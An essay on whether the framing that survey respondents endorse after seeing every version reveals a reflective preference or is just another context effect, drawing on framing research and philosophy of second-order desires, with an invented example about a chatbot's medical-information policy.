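# Does the frame people endorse after seeing every version show what they reflectively want?

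## The question and the terms it needs

A framing effect occurs when describing the same matter differently changes people's answers. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes to fight an imagined disease that was expected to kill 600 people in the United States. One group of 152 read that under the first programme "200 people will be saved", while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the second programme.

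The result has held up reasonably well, though at a smaller size. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that a joint replication by 36 teams found an effect 53% to 67% as large as the original. Gaines's own version asked 1,000 Americans in 2020 about loosening COVID restrictions and found a gap of only about five percentage points, small enough to be chance. Most other replications from the same year found a clear effect.

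Suppose a government wants to know which programme the public prefers. The two groups give opposite answers, and the percentages don't show which answer to use. One proposed remedy is to show each respondent every wording and ask which one they endorse. It is unclear whether the reply reveals what the person wants on reflection or is another answer that depends on how the question was asked.

Tversky and Kahneman had already noticed that comparing descriptions helps in some cases and not in others. In one problem, 73% of respondents chose a pair of bets that would leave them $10 worse off, whatever happened, than another pair on offer. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the bets and presented the totals, all 86 people in a fresh group chose the better pair. Comparing the descriptions settles that problem, but in the disease problem, they wrote, it is "not obvious which preferences should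 be abandoned". They also observed that the theory of rational choice requires people to remove their inconsistencies but doesn't explain how. The theory assumes that anyone who carefully asks "What do I really want?" will end up with coherent preferences, which Tversky and Kahneman doubted because of framing effects. An endorsement question relies on much the same assumption.

### Different people or the same person

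The disease problem used a between-subject design, in which each person sees only one wording. This design estimates the average effect without letting a person's answer to one wording influence their answer to the other, but it does not identify the people whose answers would change. The share choosing the sure programme fell from 72% to 22%, so if the two groups were alike, at least half of the respondents would have answered differently under the other wording. The true figure could be as high as 94%, because switches in opposite directions offset each other in the totals.

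In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, the economists Goldin and Reck (2018) work out what follows if a change of wording, when it moves people at all, moves them all the same way. Under that assumption, the 22% who chose the sure programme despite reading about deaths would have chosen it under either wording, and the 28% who gambled despite reading about lives saved would have gambled under either. The remaining half are frame-dependent, meaning their answer differs between frames. Among the consistent half, 22 in 50, or 44%, prefer the sure programme. Working out what the frame-dependent half prefer takes further, more debatable assumptions, and these are the people an endorsement question is meant to help.

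A within-subject design shows each person both wordings. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, illustrates the advantage with prices six sports-card dealers quoted to male and female buyers. When only one buyer approaches each dealer, women appear to pay $1.67 more on average. When a man and a woman approach every dealer, the average difference is $10, and we can also see that three dealers quoted women a higher price, one quoted them a lower price and two quoted both the same price.

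This extra detail brings a risk of carry-over from one condition to the next. List cites an experiment by the economist Uri Gneezy about a car seller's lie, which cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000. Of the people who judged both versions, 18% called the $250 lie very unfair, compared with 36% of those who judged only that version. A within-subject comparison is trustworthy only if the effect of one condition does not depend on which others the person goes through. List thinks this is hardest to believe in what he calls overt designs, where participants can see what the researcher is varying. Showing people every frame and asking them to pick one is about as overt as a design can be. Participants in overt designs may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and try to provide it, which is called a demand effect.

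Seeing both wordings also does not automatically make people consistent. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, report that the reversal survives when the same respondents answer both disease problems within a few minutes. When confronted with their conflicting answers, people were typically puzzled. They still wanted the sure thing when they reread the version about lives saved and the gamble when they reread the version about deaths, but they also wanted to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky give no figures for this observation, so it is hard to know how many people it describes. Researchers have often assumed that participants who notice the link between the two halves of a test will make their answers agree. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago, in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, describe the custom of hiding that link behind filler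 questions or a delay to prevent this.

### Equivalence frames, emphasis frames and context effects

The disease problem uses equivalence frames, which state the same facts in different words. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, adds the examples of 95% employment against 5% unemployment and 97% fat-free against 3% fat. Emphasis frames stress different considerations that bear on the same issue, such as free speech or public safety in the case of a Ku Klux Klan rally. Druckman argues that people who change their minds between equivalence frames violate invariance, the principle that preferences should not depend on arbitrary features of how the options are described. A change of mind between emphasis frames need not violate it, since someone who opposes the rally after reading about public safety may have concluded that safety matters more.

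"200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same facts, so it is not clear what a respondent expresses by endorsing one over the other, except perhaps a way of feeling about the risk. Choosing between a free speech frame and a public safety frame, by contrast, can express a judgement about which consideration deserves more weight.

The boundary between changing the wording and changing the information is less firm than the definitions suggest. Someone who reads that 200 of 600 people will be saved isn't explicitly told what happens to the other 400. Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996), in *An information processing view of framing effects*, doubted that respondents fill this gap as the experimenters intended. They gave 320 students eight scenarios about lives or property in danger. Without further explanation, respondents made the safe choice 64% of the time under the gain wording and 36% under the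 loss wording. Other students read a reason why saving some meant losing the rest. In the disease scenario, for example, there was only enough medicine for 200 patients, and dividing it among all 600 would probably save none of them. Among students given such reasons, the figures were 48% and 46%.

That looks like good evidence that many readers had not taken the original wordings as equivalent. But DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, found a framing effect even when both options were completely described. Only 97 of their participants faced such a choice, but DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, found the effect again with 477. So gaps in the descriptions probably account for only part of the effect. Combining the two descriptions in one question does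 not produce a neutral wording either. Gaines tried this and found weak evidence that people who read about both lives and deaths chose the certain option slightly more often than people who read only about lives saved. One might have expected their choices to fall between those of that group and those of people who read only about deaths.

Answers also shift with features outside a question's wording, such as its position, its layout or the questions around it. These shifts are called context effects. Greenberg, Huff and colleagues (2021), in *Using Randomization to Learn About Framing Effects on LGBTQ Rights Questions*, found one by accident when a telephone survey of 1,100 American adults asked twice whether small business owners should be able to refuse service to gay or lesbian people on religious grounds. Support was 38% in a set of questions about LGBTQ rights and 30% in a later set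 about refusing service to various groups. The answer options also differed, but they probably don't explain the gap, because support was 42% and 40% when the question came first in its set. In the later set, support fell to between 24% and 31% among people who had first been asked about refusing African Americans, Jews, Muslims, atheists or transgender people. Overall, 29% of respondents gave inconsistent answers.

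Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the best estimate may come from respondents who were asked the question before the neighbouring questions could frame it. An endorsement question cannot be asked first, because respondents have to see the frames before they answer it, and the order of those frames could affect their answers.

### Full exposure, with an example

Full exposure means showing a respondent all the frames in a study before asking the final question. The example used throughout is an invented case in which a company must decide whether its chatbot should withhold risky medical information, such as the dose at which a common medicine becomes dangerous. One frame presents withholding as "protecting users", the other as "restricting what adults may know". These are emphasis frames because they describe the same policy but stress different considerations.

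1. The respondent reads the "protecting users" version and chooses between withholding the information and providing it.
2. The respondent reads the "restricting what adults may know" version and chooses again. A careful researcher gives half of the sample the two versions in the opposite order.
3. The researcher shows both versions together, perhaps with the respondent's two answers beside them.
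4. The researcher puts the endorsement prompt, which is the exact question that asks for the endorsement, with its answer options. It might be "Which of these descriptions do you stand behind?"

A respondent might choose withholding under the first version and providing under the second, then endorse the frame "protecting users". Her endorsement might show that, on reflection, she wants the chatbot to withhold. If she had given the same answer both times, the endorsement would not change the policy result. The value of the procedure therefore depends on whether this inference is right for respondents whose answers change with the frame.

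### What an endorsement can mean

She may have meant only that "protecting users" describes what the chatbot does more clearly or accurately. That judgement about language doesn't commit her to any policy. A person can think that "restricting what adults may know" literally describes withholding information and still want the chatbot to withhold it.

Or perhaps she already favours withholding by the time she reaches the prompt, and picks the wording that makes the best case for it. Her endorsement then repeats a first-order preference, a preference between the options themselves. This is a problem for the procedure because whatever tipped her towards withholding, including the order of the versions, would also influence her endorsement.

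On the reading the procedure needs, she notices both inclinations in herself and wants the one that "protecting users" brings out to be the one that counts. Only this is a second-order preference, a preference about which first-order preference to have or act on. Philosophers have used this idea to explain what makes a desire a person's own. A second-order preference can conflict with her stronger inclination. For example, she might badly want to know everything herself and still want her concern for vulnerable users to decide the matter. It also need not be a reflective preference, which is what she would prefer after adequate information and thought, because people can form second-order preferences in haste.

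Respondents can read a question about which description they "stand behind" in any of these ways, and they may tick a box without having settled on one.

### Notation

Some notation helps keep the two levels apart. Here c(f) is the option a person chooses under frame f. This notation is adapted from Salant and Rubinstein (2008), who write c(A, f) for a choice from a set of alternatives A. We can omit A because the alternatives never change in the chatbot case. Their definition of a frame covers only information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives. That suits equivalence frames but is too narrow for emphasis frames, so this section uses only their notation. If P is the frame "protecting users" and R is the frame "restricting what adults may know", a respondent is frame-dependent if c(P) ≠ c(R).

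The notation e(o, q) stands for the frame that a person endorses after seeing the frames in order o and answering endorsement prompt q. A researcher would then record c(e(o, q)), the person's policy choice under the endorsed frame. For the respondent above, e(o, q) = P and c(P) is to withhold. If the opposite order had led her to endorse R, the researcher would have recorded a preference for providing the information. The framing effect would have remained, because the order of the frames would have changed which frame she endorsed and therefore which choice was recorded.

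The dispute is whether e stays the same when o and q change and, if it does, what that means. The first part is hard to test. Changing q can change what is being asked. Someone may find R the more accurate description and still want the preference that P brings out to count, so giving different replies to prompts about accuracy and about what should count doesn't show instability. A fair test needs prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. Changing o doesn't change what is being asked, but a person can meet the frames for the first time only once. Researchers must either compare groups who saw different orders, which doesn't show which individuals would change their endorsement, or retest the same people, who may remember the first round.

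Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose the same option under every frame really prefer it, and they acknowledge that the assumption fails when a bias leads people into the same mistake each time. A constant e would call for similar caution. A respondent who endorses P under every order and prompt may want her protective preference to count, but she may instead find P better worded every time, or favour withholding every time and choose the description to match. A constant e would be strong evidence that order and phrasing did not produce her reply, but it would not settle whether the reply was second-order.

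## The case that an endorsed frame shows a reflective preference

The chatbot respondent's endorsement of "protecting users" can reasonably break the tie between her two policy answers only if it is a judgement about those answers and not just a third answer of the same kind. Three philosophers and an economist worked out what such a judgement might be between 1971 and 1989. They weren't writing about surveys, so their ideas need some adapting to apply to frames.

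### Wanting one desire to win

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson, *Free Will*, 1982), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that persons differ from other creatures that have desires and make choices because persons also care which of their desires they act on. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt is mainly interested in a narrower class, second-order volitions. Someone has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be effective, meaning that it moves her all the way to action.

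Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and may even arrange things so that he can't, so he has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Similarly, a respondent might be glad that "restricting what adults may know" bothers her, because she thinks it ought to bother people, without wanting that feeling to decide the policy. If asked which description resonates with her, she may well pick that one. To learn her second-order volition, a researcher has to ask which of her two answers should decide the policy.

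Frankfurt then compares two addicts who always give in to their craving. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The unwilling addict makes the desire to abstain more truly his own by siding with it, so he can sensibly complain that the craving moves him against his will. Both men take the drug, so a record of their choices would not distinguish them. Similarly, two people can give the same pair of conflicting answers under different frames when only one of them cares which answer counts. This is a good reason to ask people about their preferences as well as record their choices.

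The comparison has limits. Frankfurt's addict is trying to control his own conduct, while the respondent is helping to choose a rule for millions of users, so her "effective" preference can only be the one that determines her vote. Frankfurt also says in a footnote that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake.

### Ranking preferences

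Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who worked on decision theory, gave the idea a formal shape in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). Jeffrey treats preference as a relation between propositions, which are things that can be true or false. "The chatbot withholds the information" is a proposition, and so is "I prefer that the chatbot withhold it". A person can therefore prefer one preference to another in just the sense in which she prefers one policy to another. Jeffrey's example is a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. If S means that he smokes, ¬S means that he doesn't, and A ≻ B means that he prefers A to B, then both of these lines can be true:

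- S ≻ ¬S
- (¬S ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ ¬S)

They don't contradict each other, because the first compares two ways of behaving and the second compares two states of mind.

Now let W mean that the chatbot withholds the information. Under the "protecting users" frame, P, the respondent has the preference W ≻ ¬W. Under the "restricting what adults may know" frame, R, she has ¬W ≻ W. If her endorsement of P is a second-order preference, it adds a third line:

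- (W ≻ ¬W) ≻ (¬W ≻ W)

Jeffrey's smoker prefers to smoke but wishes he preferred not to. The respondent has also shown two conflicting preferences, one under each frame, and when she endorses a frame after seeing every version, she tells us which preference she would rather have.

In Jeffrey's decision theory, however, the desirability of a proposition depends on everything that would probably be true if it were true. She might like being a person who favours withholding because her cautious colleagues would approve of her, whatever she thinks the chatbot should do. The third line would then be true but a poor guide to policy.

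In *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Sen (1977) objected that economists often use a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her view of what should be done and her actual choices, although these can differ. He proposed adding a meta-ranking, which ranks the possible orderings of outcomes. A meta-ranking can rank these orderings by how moral they are, but Sen thought it could also express wishes such as "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more".

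Two policies can be strictly ordered in only two ways, so Sen's structure adds little to Jeffrey's. It becomes more useful when there are compromises. Suppose the company could also provide the information with a warning, or only to people who prove they are adults. The four policies can then be strictly ordered in 24 ways. The table shows two orderings that the respondent might give under the two frames, and a third she might have reached on her own.

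| Rank | After "protecting users" | After "restricting what adults may know" | On her own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Withhold from everyone | Provide with a warning | Provide to verified adults |
| 2 | Provide to verified adults | Provide freely | Provide with a warning |
| 3 | Provide with a warning | Provide to verified adults | Withhold from everyone |
| 4 | Provide freely | Withhold from everyone | Provide freely |

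Endorsing P places the "protecting users" ordering above the "restricting" one in her meta-ranking, but not above the ordering she would have reached on her own, because the researcher never offered that one. She may have no view about how those two compare, since Sen expected meta-rankings to be incomplete in many cases. A researcher who records "withhold from everyone" as her considered policy therefore claims more than her endorsement supports, which is only a comparison between the frames on offer.

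In the earlier notation, e(o, q) is, on this view, the frame her meta-ranking places higher. Changing the order of the frames, o, should not affect the result, and neither should rewording the prompt, q, as long as the request stays the same.

### Why seeing every frame might help

Frankfurt, Jeffrey and Sen explain what a second-order preference is, but their accounts cover hasty preferences as well as careful ones. The philosopher David Lewis supplies a condition for trusting such a preference. In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989), he defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then has to explain what valuing is and which conditions are ideal.

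For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict may desire his daze but not value it, because he would rather not desire it. Lewis's ideal conditions for valuing require the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Someone who has hardly imagined living without law, custom or loyalty may admire or reject such a life blindly. His attitude becomes better evidence of its value once he vividly and thoroughly imagines how things would be if he lived that way, and perhaps also if he didn't.

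Seeing every version could move a respondent closer to this condition. "Protecting users" may lead her to picture a distressed teenager looking up a dangerous dose. "Restricting what adults may know" may lead her to picture a man caring for his sick mother, who needs to know how much of her medicine is too much. If she has pictured only the teenager, she has judged the policy with little idea of how it would affect the carer.

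But a short label doesn't guarantee that a respondent pictures anybody. Imaginative acquaintance takes much more effort than reading two phrases on a screen. If Lewis is right about the ideal conditions, a study that gave respondents a page about each person affected would be more likely to reveal what they value than one that showed them two slogans, though even that study would fall well short of the fullest acquaintance possible. Lewis also denies that our beliefs about value are automatically true, so his theory allows a sincere endorsement to be mistaken.

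### The argument

These ideas can be combined into an argument for giving an endorsement special weight:

1. A person who has seen only one frame tends to overlook considerations that matter to her, or to give them too little weight. (Empirical)
2. Seeing all the frames brings those considerations to her attention and corrects the oversight. (Empirical)
3. A judgement that she makes after correcting an oversight has more authority than one that she made before. (Normative)
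4. Her endorsement expresses a judgement of this kind about which of her preferences should count. (Empirical)
5. So her preference under the endorsed frame deserves more weight than her preference under the other. (Normative conclusion)

The phrase "too little weight" in premise 1 could reflect the researcher's own opinion about medical information. To keep the premise empirical, we can use her standard instead of the researcher's. She gave the carer too little weight if, once she had thought of him, she would agree that she should have considered him earlier.

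Premise 1 is most plausible for emphasis frames. It is less plausible for equivalence frames, although seeing both wordings could help readers who misunderstood one of them. Some people still showed a framing effect when DeKay and Dou gave them complete descriptions, and they had not simply missed a fact. So the argument gives much less reason to trust an endorsement in such cases.

The best support for premise 3 comes from cases where people have clearly made a mistake, as in Tversky and Kahneman's problem about two pairs of bets. Few people would give the choices of those who hadn't seen the totals as much weight as the choices of those who had. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball used a similar idea when they showed people inconsistencies in their own choices about retirement savings and let them revise.

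The chatbot case is harder because there is no sum to check. An outsider could not point to an error by someone who favours withholding after thinking about the carer, or by someone who changes her mind. A defender of the argument can reply that forgetting the carer was still an oversight, and that people ordinarily trust their own judgement more once they have noticed what they missed. On this view, a person's judgement has more authority when she has considered more of what she herself cares about. That seems reasonable, although critics of full-information theories, which define a person's good by what she would want if fully informed, deny that more information always gives a judgement more authority.

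The conclusion depends on premise 4, which is easy to miss. The premise fails for a respondent who fully corrects her oversight but then chooses a description only because it is better written.

### Is a higher-order desire just another desire?

Even if premise 4 is true and she wants her protective preference to count, that want may not settle anything. In *Free Agency*, the philosopher Gary Watson (1975) points out that a person could be a wanton about her second-order desires, meaning that she has several and does not care which prevails. Second-order desires are still desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. If a desire needs the backing of a higher-order desire to have authority, the second-order desire needs a third-order desire behind it, and so on without end.

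A survey could run into the same regress. The respondent wants her protective answer to count, but she also wants her other answer to count because she prides herself on being open-minded. The researcher could ask which of these desires she endorses, and then ask the same about her reply. A later answer would not have more authority just because it came later.

In 1971 Frankfurt anticipated the problem that any desire can be questioned at a higher order. He wrote that when a person identifies decisively with one of their desires, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work can properly insist that there is no further question about whether he wants to want this. Watson objected that if a decisive commitment just means refusing to consider higher-order desires, stopping there is arbitrary.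 If it means something more, he argued, then the commitment makes the desire the person's own, whatever the desire's order.

According to Smith and Sayre-McCord's *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), Frankfurt developed his idea further in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). There he compares a person making up her mind to someone checking arithmetic. The checker could continue forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once she is confident that another check would give the same result. On this account, a commitment is decisive when a person makes it believing that no further accurate inquiry would require her to change her mind. It is wholehearted when she is no longer divided about where she stands, even if she still feels the desire she has rejected.

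This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but anyone who gives it also seems to concede Watson's other point. The authority now comes from the person's confidence that her decision would survive more thought, and she could have that confidence about a first-order decision too. Scanlon, another philosopher, observes that many of Frankfurt's articles try to explain the sense in which a desire is a person's own, and that this sense has proved elusive.

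Watson's alternative may suit the endorsement question better than Frankfurt's theory. He thinks people usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires should win. Their values are the principles and ends they would put forward, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. Once someone judges an action best, her reasons for that judgement also lead her to want her desire for that action to prevail. This second-order volition normally results from her judgement and is not the source of the judgement's authority.

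Suppose a respondent decides in favour of withholding and then endorses "protecting users" because it fits that decision. The earlier worry was that her endorsement merely repeats a first-order preference. On Watson's view, this needn't matter if she reached that preference by thinking about what is worth doing, but it would matter a great deal if she reached it because she happened to see "protecting users" first. The researcher therefore needs to know how she reached the preference, and knowing that her reply was second-order isn't enough.

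Watson also gives a reason to be wary of frames that sound virtuous. A woman brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may still feel guilty about it, and describe it in moral language, after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. Watson would say that she no longer values staying married and has only kept an aversion from her upbringing. One exercise in the notes for a philosophy course at Pomona College is to imagine someone who would be freer acting on her first-order desires than on her second-order ones, and this woman could be an example. The frame "protecting users" may appeal to a respondent in a similar way. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might also have effective second-order volitions. If they might, having such a volition does not show that it came about in a way we should respect.

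### Can one click be a commitment?

Frankfurt's theory doesn't require a long struggle, since he allows that some people who want to be kind are moved by kindness without forethought or effort. A nurse who has spent 20 years deciding what to tell patients about their medicines might read both descriptions, choose one within three seconds and mean it wholeheartedly, because she has already made the commitment that her choice reflects.

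Most respondents have probably never thought about what chatbots should say about medicine doses, so the click itself would have to create the commitment. It is hard to see how it could, since they give up nothing by clicking and aren't bound by their choice. They may also have no belief about whether further inquiry would change their minds, and Frankfurt's later account requires one. If the prompt offers only two options, someone who doesn't care which of her preferences wins will still pick one, and her answer will look exactly like the nurse's.

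People can also know a norm without accepting it. In his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith discusses a rule of etiquette that a letter written in the third person should be answered in the third person. A person can recognise that etiquette requires this without wanting to comply. Similarly, a respondent may recognise "protecting users" as the description that responsible people are supposed to endorse, and click on it without wanting it to guide anything.

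A click can be evidence of a commitment, but it is weak evidence on its own. It would be easy to also ask the person who clicked how likely she thinks it is that learning more would change her mind. This comes close to what Frankfurt means by decisiveness, although people are often wrong about how firm their opinions are.

### What the view predicts

If endorsements usually express reflective preferences, three things should follow.

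**Endorsements that reflect a meta-ranking should survive changes of order and prompt.** A respondent who endorses P because she has thought about both the teenager and the carer, and judges that the teenager's safety matters more, should reach the same judgement whichever she read about first. She should also give the same answer to "Which of your two answers should decide the policy?" and "Which of your two answers do you want us to count?", since these ask for much the same thing. We should expect some noise, because people misread questions and some are close to undecided. But if a large share of respondents endorsed whichever frame they saw last, their endorsements could hardly reflect a meta-ranking.

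**Endorsements should last.** Watson notes that a strong desire can influence what a person calls worthwhile while she feels it, although she would judge differently before and afterwards. An endorsement given just after reading an alarming description could be like this. Asking again a few weeks later, when the alarm has faded, would help to show whether it was. The view allows people to change their minds, since Lewis's conditions become better satisfied as a person imagines more, but it predicts that they will usually be able to point to something they have since learned or thought about. If many people reversed their endorsements without any such reason, they would not have been decisive in Frankfurt's sense, however confident they felt.

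**They should guide later choices, even when the result is unwelcome.** Suppose our respondent endorses "protecting users" and is later asked about a rule that would stop the chatbot from telling her the maximum dose of her own medicine. If she really wants her protective preference to count, she should be more willing to accept this rule than a similar person who endorsed the other frame, though it may annoy her. This test is harder than repeating the original question because a respondent who merely liked the wording has little reason to put up with the inconvenience.

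One failure would not show that she lacked a second-order volition. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has one and gives in to his craving every time. Smith also allows that despair, exhaustion or apathy can stop people from being moved by what they judge desirable. But Watson holds that if a person were never inclined to act on a supposed value in suitable circumstances, we would have good reason to deny that she held it. The unwilling addict fights his craving, and someone who holds the protective value but gives in to curiosity should also show some conflict, such as regretting that she looked up the dose elsewhere or supporting a rule that makes it harder for her to do so. If she drops "protecting users" the first time it keeps her from something she wants, and sees nothing that needs explaining, she probably never wanted it to decide the matter.

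## The case that endorsement is another context effect

A respondent who endorses "protecting users" and drops it at the first inconvenience may never have been committed to it. She may have had no view about which of her two answers should count until a researcher asked for one. If she formed that view on the spot from what was on the screen, her endorsement is a third answer that depends on how the researcher asked, and there is no special reason to let it decide between the other two.

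### Preferences people build when asked

In *The construction of preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) reviewed two decades of research and argued that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, rather than reporting ones they already had. Much of the evidence comes from asking about the same things in two ways that should produce the same ranking. For example, people may choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. Naming a price probably draws attention to the size of the prize, because both are amounts of money. The theory of rational choice assumes procedure invariance, which means that the method of asking should not change the ranking. Slovic asked in what sense preferences exist if the method does change it.

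The book that Lichtenstein and Slovic later edited under the same title describes people building preferences from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. An endorsement prompt contains several such cues. The version the respondent read last is fresh in her mind, "protecting" is a warmer word than "restricting", and the phrase "stand behind" suggests that a responsible person would have an answer to stand behind. The question is also unfamiliar. People choose between options and think about prices every week, but hardly anyone has had to say which of their own survey answers ought to count. If they have to construct answers to familiar questions, they probably don't have an answer to this one ready.

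A constructed preference can feel firm at the time. Simon and colleagues (2008) studied how people's preferences shift while they make a decision. They interpreted the shifts as constraint satisfaction, in which people adjust how they see the considerations until most of them favour the same option. Someone leaning towards a job with a long commute might start to think that commuting isn't so bad. The shifts had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Simon and colleagues concluded that people construct preferences to serve the decision in front of them, without binding themselves in later decisions.

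If endorsements work like this, our respondent may reach "protecting users" by playing down the carer's need for information until the choice feels easy. She would then endorse it sincerely and with some confidence, but a researcher could learn little from her confidence, because deciding tends to produce it. Asking how likely she is to change her mind would therefore be a poor check on her endorsement, since she may be quite sure that she won't and still feel differently a few hours later.

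### A side-by-side display is also a context

Seeing things together has effects of its own. This complicates one possible defense of endorsement, which accepts that each frame sways people in its own direction but holds that these effects cancel out when the frames are shown together. Psychologists call considering several options at once joint evaluation, and considering one option in isolation separate evaluation. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many studies in which people's preferences changed systematically between the two.

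The best-known case comes from Hsee (1996), who asked people to value two second-hand music dictionaries from 1993. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some people saw both dictionaries and others saw only one. The table gives the average prices they were willing to pay, as reported in Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays.

| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
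|---|---|---|
| People who saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| People who saw both | $19 | $27 |

People valued the intact dictionary at $4 more than the torn one when they saw only one of them, and at $8 less when they saw both. Hsee and his colleagues explain such reversals by what they call evaluability. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see one with 10,000.

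Showing options together changes what people compare them with. According to *Weighing the Options*, a Chicago Booth article about Hsee's research, a buyer who sees a single house compares it with an average house or perhaps a friend's house, while a buyer who sees two houses mostly compares them with each other. So joint evaluation replaces one reference point with another, which the seller or researcher has chosen.

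Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that neither separate nor joint evaluation is generally more trustworthy. In separate evaluation, people neglect features that are hard to judge alone. In joint evaluation, they can give too much weight to a feature simply because the options differ on it, and someone who controls the comparison can exploit this. Which mode is better depends on the purpose of the judgement. For the dictionaries, joint evaluation is probably better, at least for a buyer who means to look things up.

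The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2018) reproduces an example from Sunstein about two candidates for Congress. One would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. The clean candidate tends to do better when people evaluate the candidates separately, and the other does better when people see both. The joint verdict is much less obviously an improvement here than it is with the dictionaries. Seeing 5,000 next to 1,000 makes the jobs easy to weigh, but it doesn't show that jobs matter more than obeying the law. The choice between emphasis frames is more like this case than the dictionary one, since it also depends on how much weight different considerations deserve.

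Joint evaluation can also mislead people about what they will care about later. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often choose between options side by side and then live with only one. A shopper might pay extra for a slightly sharper television and never notice the sharpness at home, where there is no second screen. Similarly, a chatbot user will experience one policy without the rival description next to it. This worry is limited, because a respondent judging a rule for millions of people isn't mainly predicting her own enjoyment.

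Hsee also varied whether people saw one object or two, whereas the chatbot respondent sees two descriptions of one policy, so nobody can infer from the dictionary prices how many people would change their endorsement. The mechanism still carries over. Alone, "protecting users" sounds like something any decent company would do. It may start to look evasive next to "restricting what adults may know", or generous next to "refusing to answer questions about health". The policy is the same in each case, and the researcher decides which competing description the respondent sees.

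The notation e(o, q) for the endorsed frame includes the order of the frames, o, and the prompt, q, but omits the list of frames on display, L. It should be e(L, o, q). The policy choice the researcher records, c(e(L, o, q)), therefore also depends on the list.

Moving the choice up a level does not, in general, remove this dependence on context. Economists sometimes let people choose between menus, the sets of options they will later face, hoping to learn more than an ordinary choice would reveal. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky report that such methods can mismeasure welfare because people's preferences depend on the set of options on offer.

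### Would full information settle it?

Perhaps two short labels tell respondents too little, and their endorsements would become trustworthy as they learned more. This is the hope behind Lewis's idea of the fullest imaginative acquaintance, and behind the full-information theories that define a person's good by her fully informed wishes. If those theories were right, seeing every frame would at least bring a person closer to a definite set of wishes. But several philosophers have argued that there is no single set of wishes that full information would lead her to.

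J. David Velleman's objection in *Brandt's Definition of 'Good'* (1988) bears most directly on frames. The philosopher Richard Brandt had defined a person's good in terms of the desires that would survive vivid and repeated exposure to the relevant facts. Velleman replied that a person can only take in facts under some representation, such as a sentence or a picture, and that different representations of the same facts can move her in different ways. So there may be no single answer to what she would want if she knew the facts. He added that no actual person could know everything unless her mind changed, and that the many possible changes might leave her with different desires.

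Velleman's first point could almost describe "200 saved" and "400 die". A page showing both wordings is a third representation with its own effects. Gaines's combined wording is slight evidence of this, because it did not produce answers midway between those for the other two. In the chatbot case, a researcher could present the carer in a sentence, in a photograph or as one of an estimated number of carers who ask about doses each year. All three might be accurate and still lead to different endorsements. Adding more frames wouldn't help much, because somebody still has to decide how to write and arrange them.

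Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable because a fully informed version of a person could not compare all the lives open to her. He thinks some lives can only be judged from the inside, so this ideal judge would have to experience them. If she lives them one after another and remembers each, the earlier lives will affect how she experiences the later ones. Sobel's example is an Amish person who has never known any other way of life. The judge can't find out what that is like if she remembers several others.

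Sobel therefore considers a judge who forgets each life before starting the next and gets all her memories back at the end. According to *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he doubts that this helps, because suddenly remembering a life, along with many others, may be very unlike living it, and she may be unable to assess what she remembers. He also worries that the process could drive her mad. Another objection, which he calls the problem of too many voices, is that people's outlooks change over time, so each stage of a person's life has a different ideal judge, and these judges may disagree.

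Reading two frames is much less dramatic, but some of this still applies. A respondent who reads the "restricting" version second has already pictured a teenager in distress when she reads it. Waiting several weeks between the two versions would be a mild form of Sobel's amnesia, and it would also force her to compare her present reaction with a faded memory of the other. The problem of too many voices arises here as well. She had one opinion after the first version, perhaps another after the second, and a third when she saw them together, and she may have a fourth next month. The endorsement procedure counts only the third, and a researcher needs a reason for that choice other than convenience.

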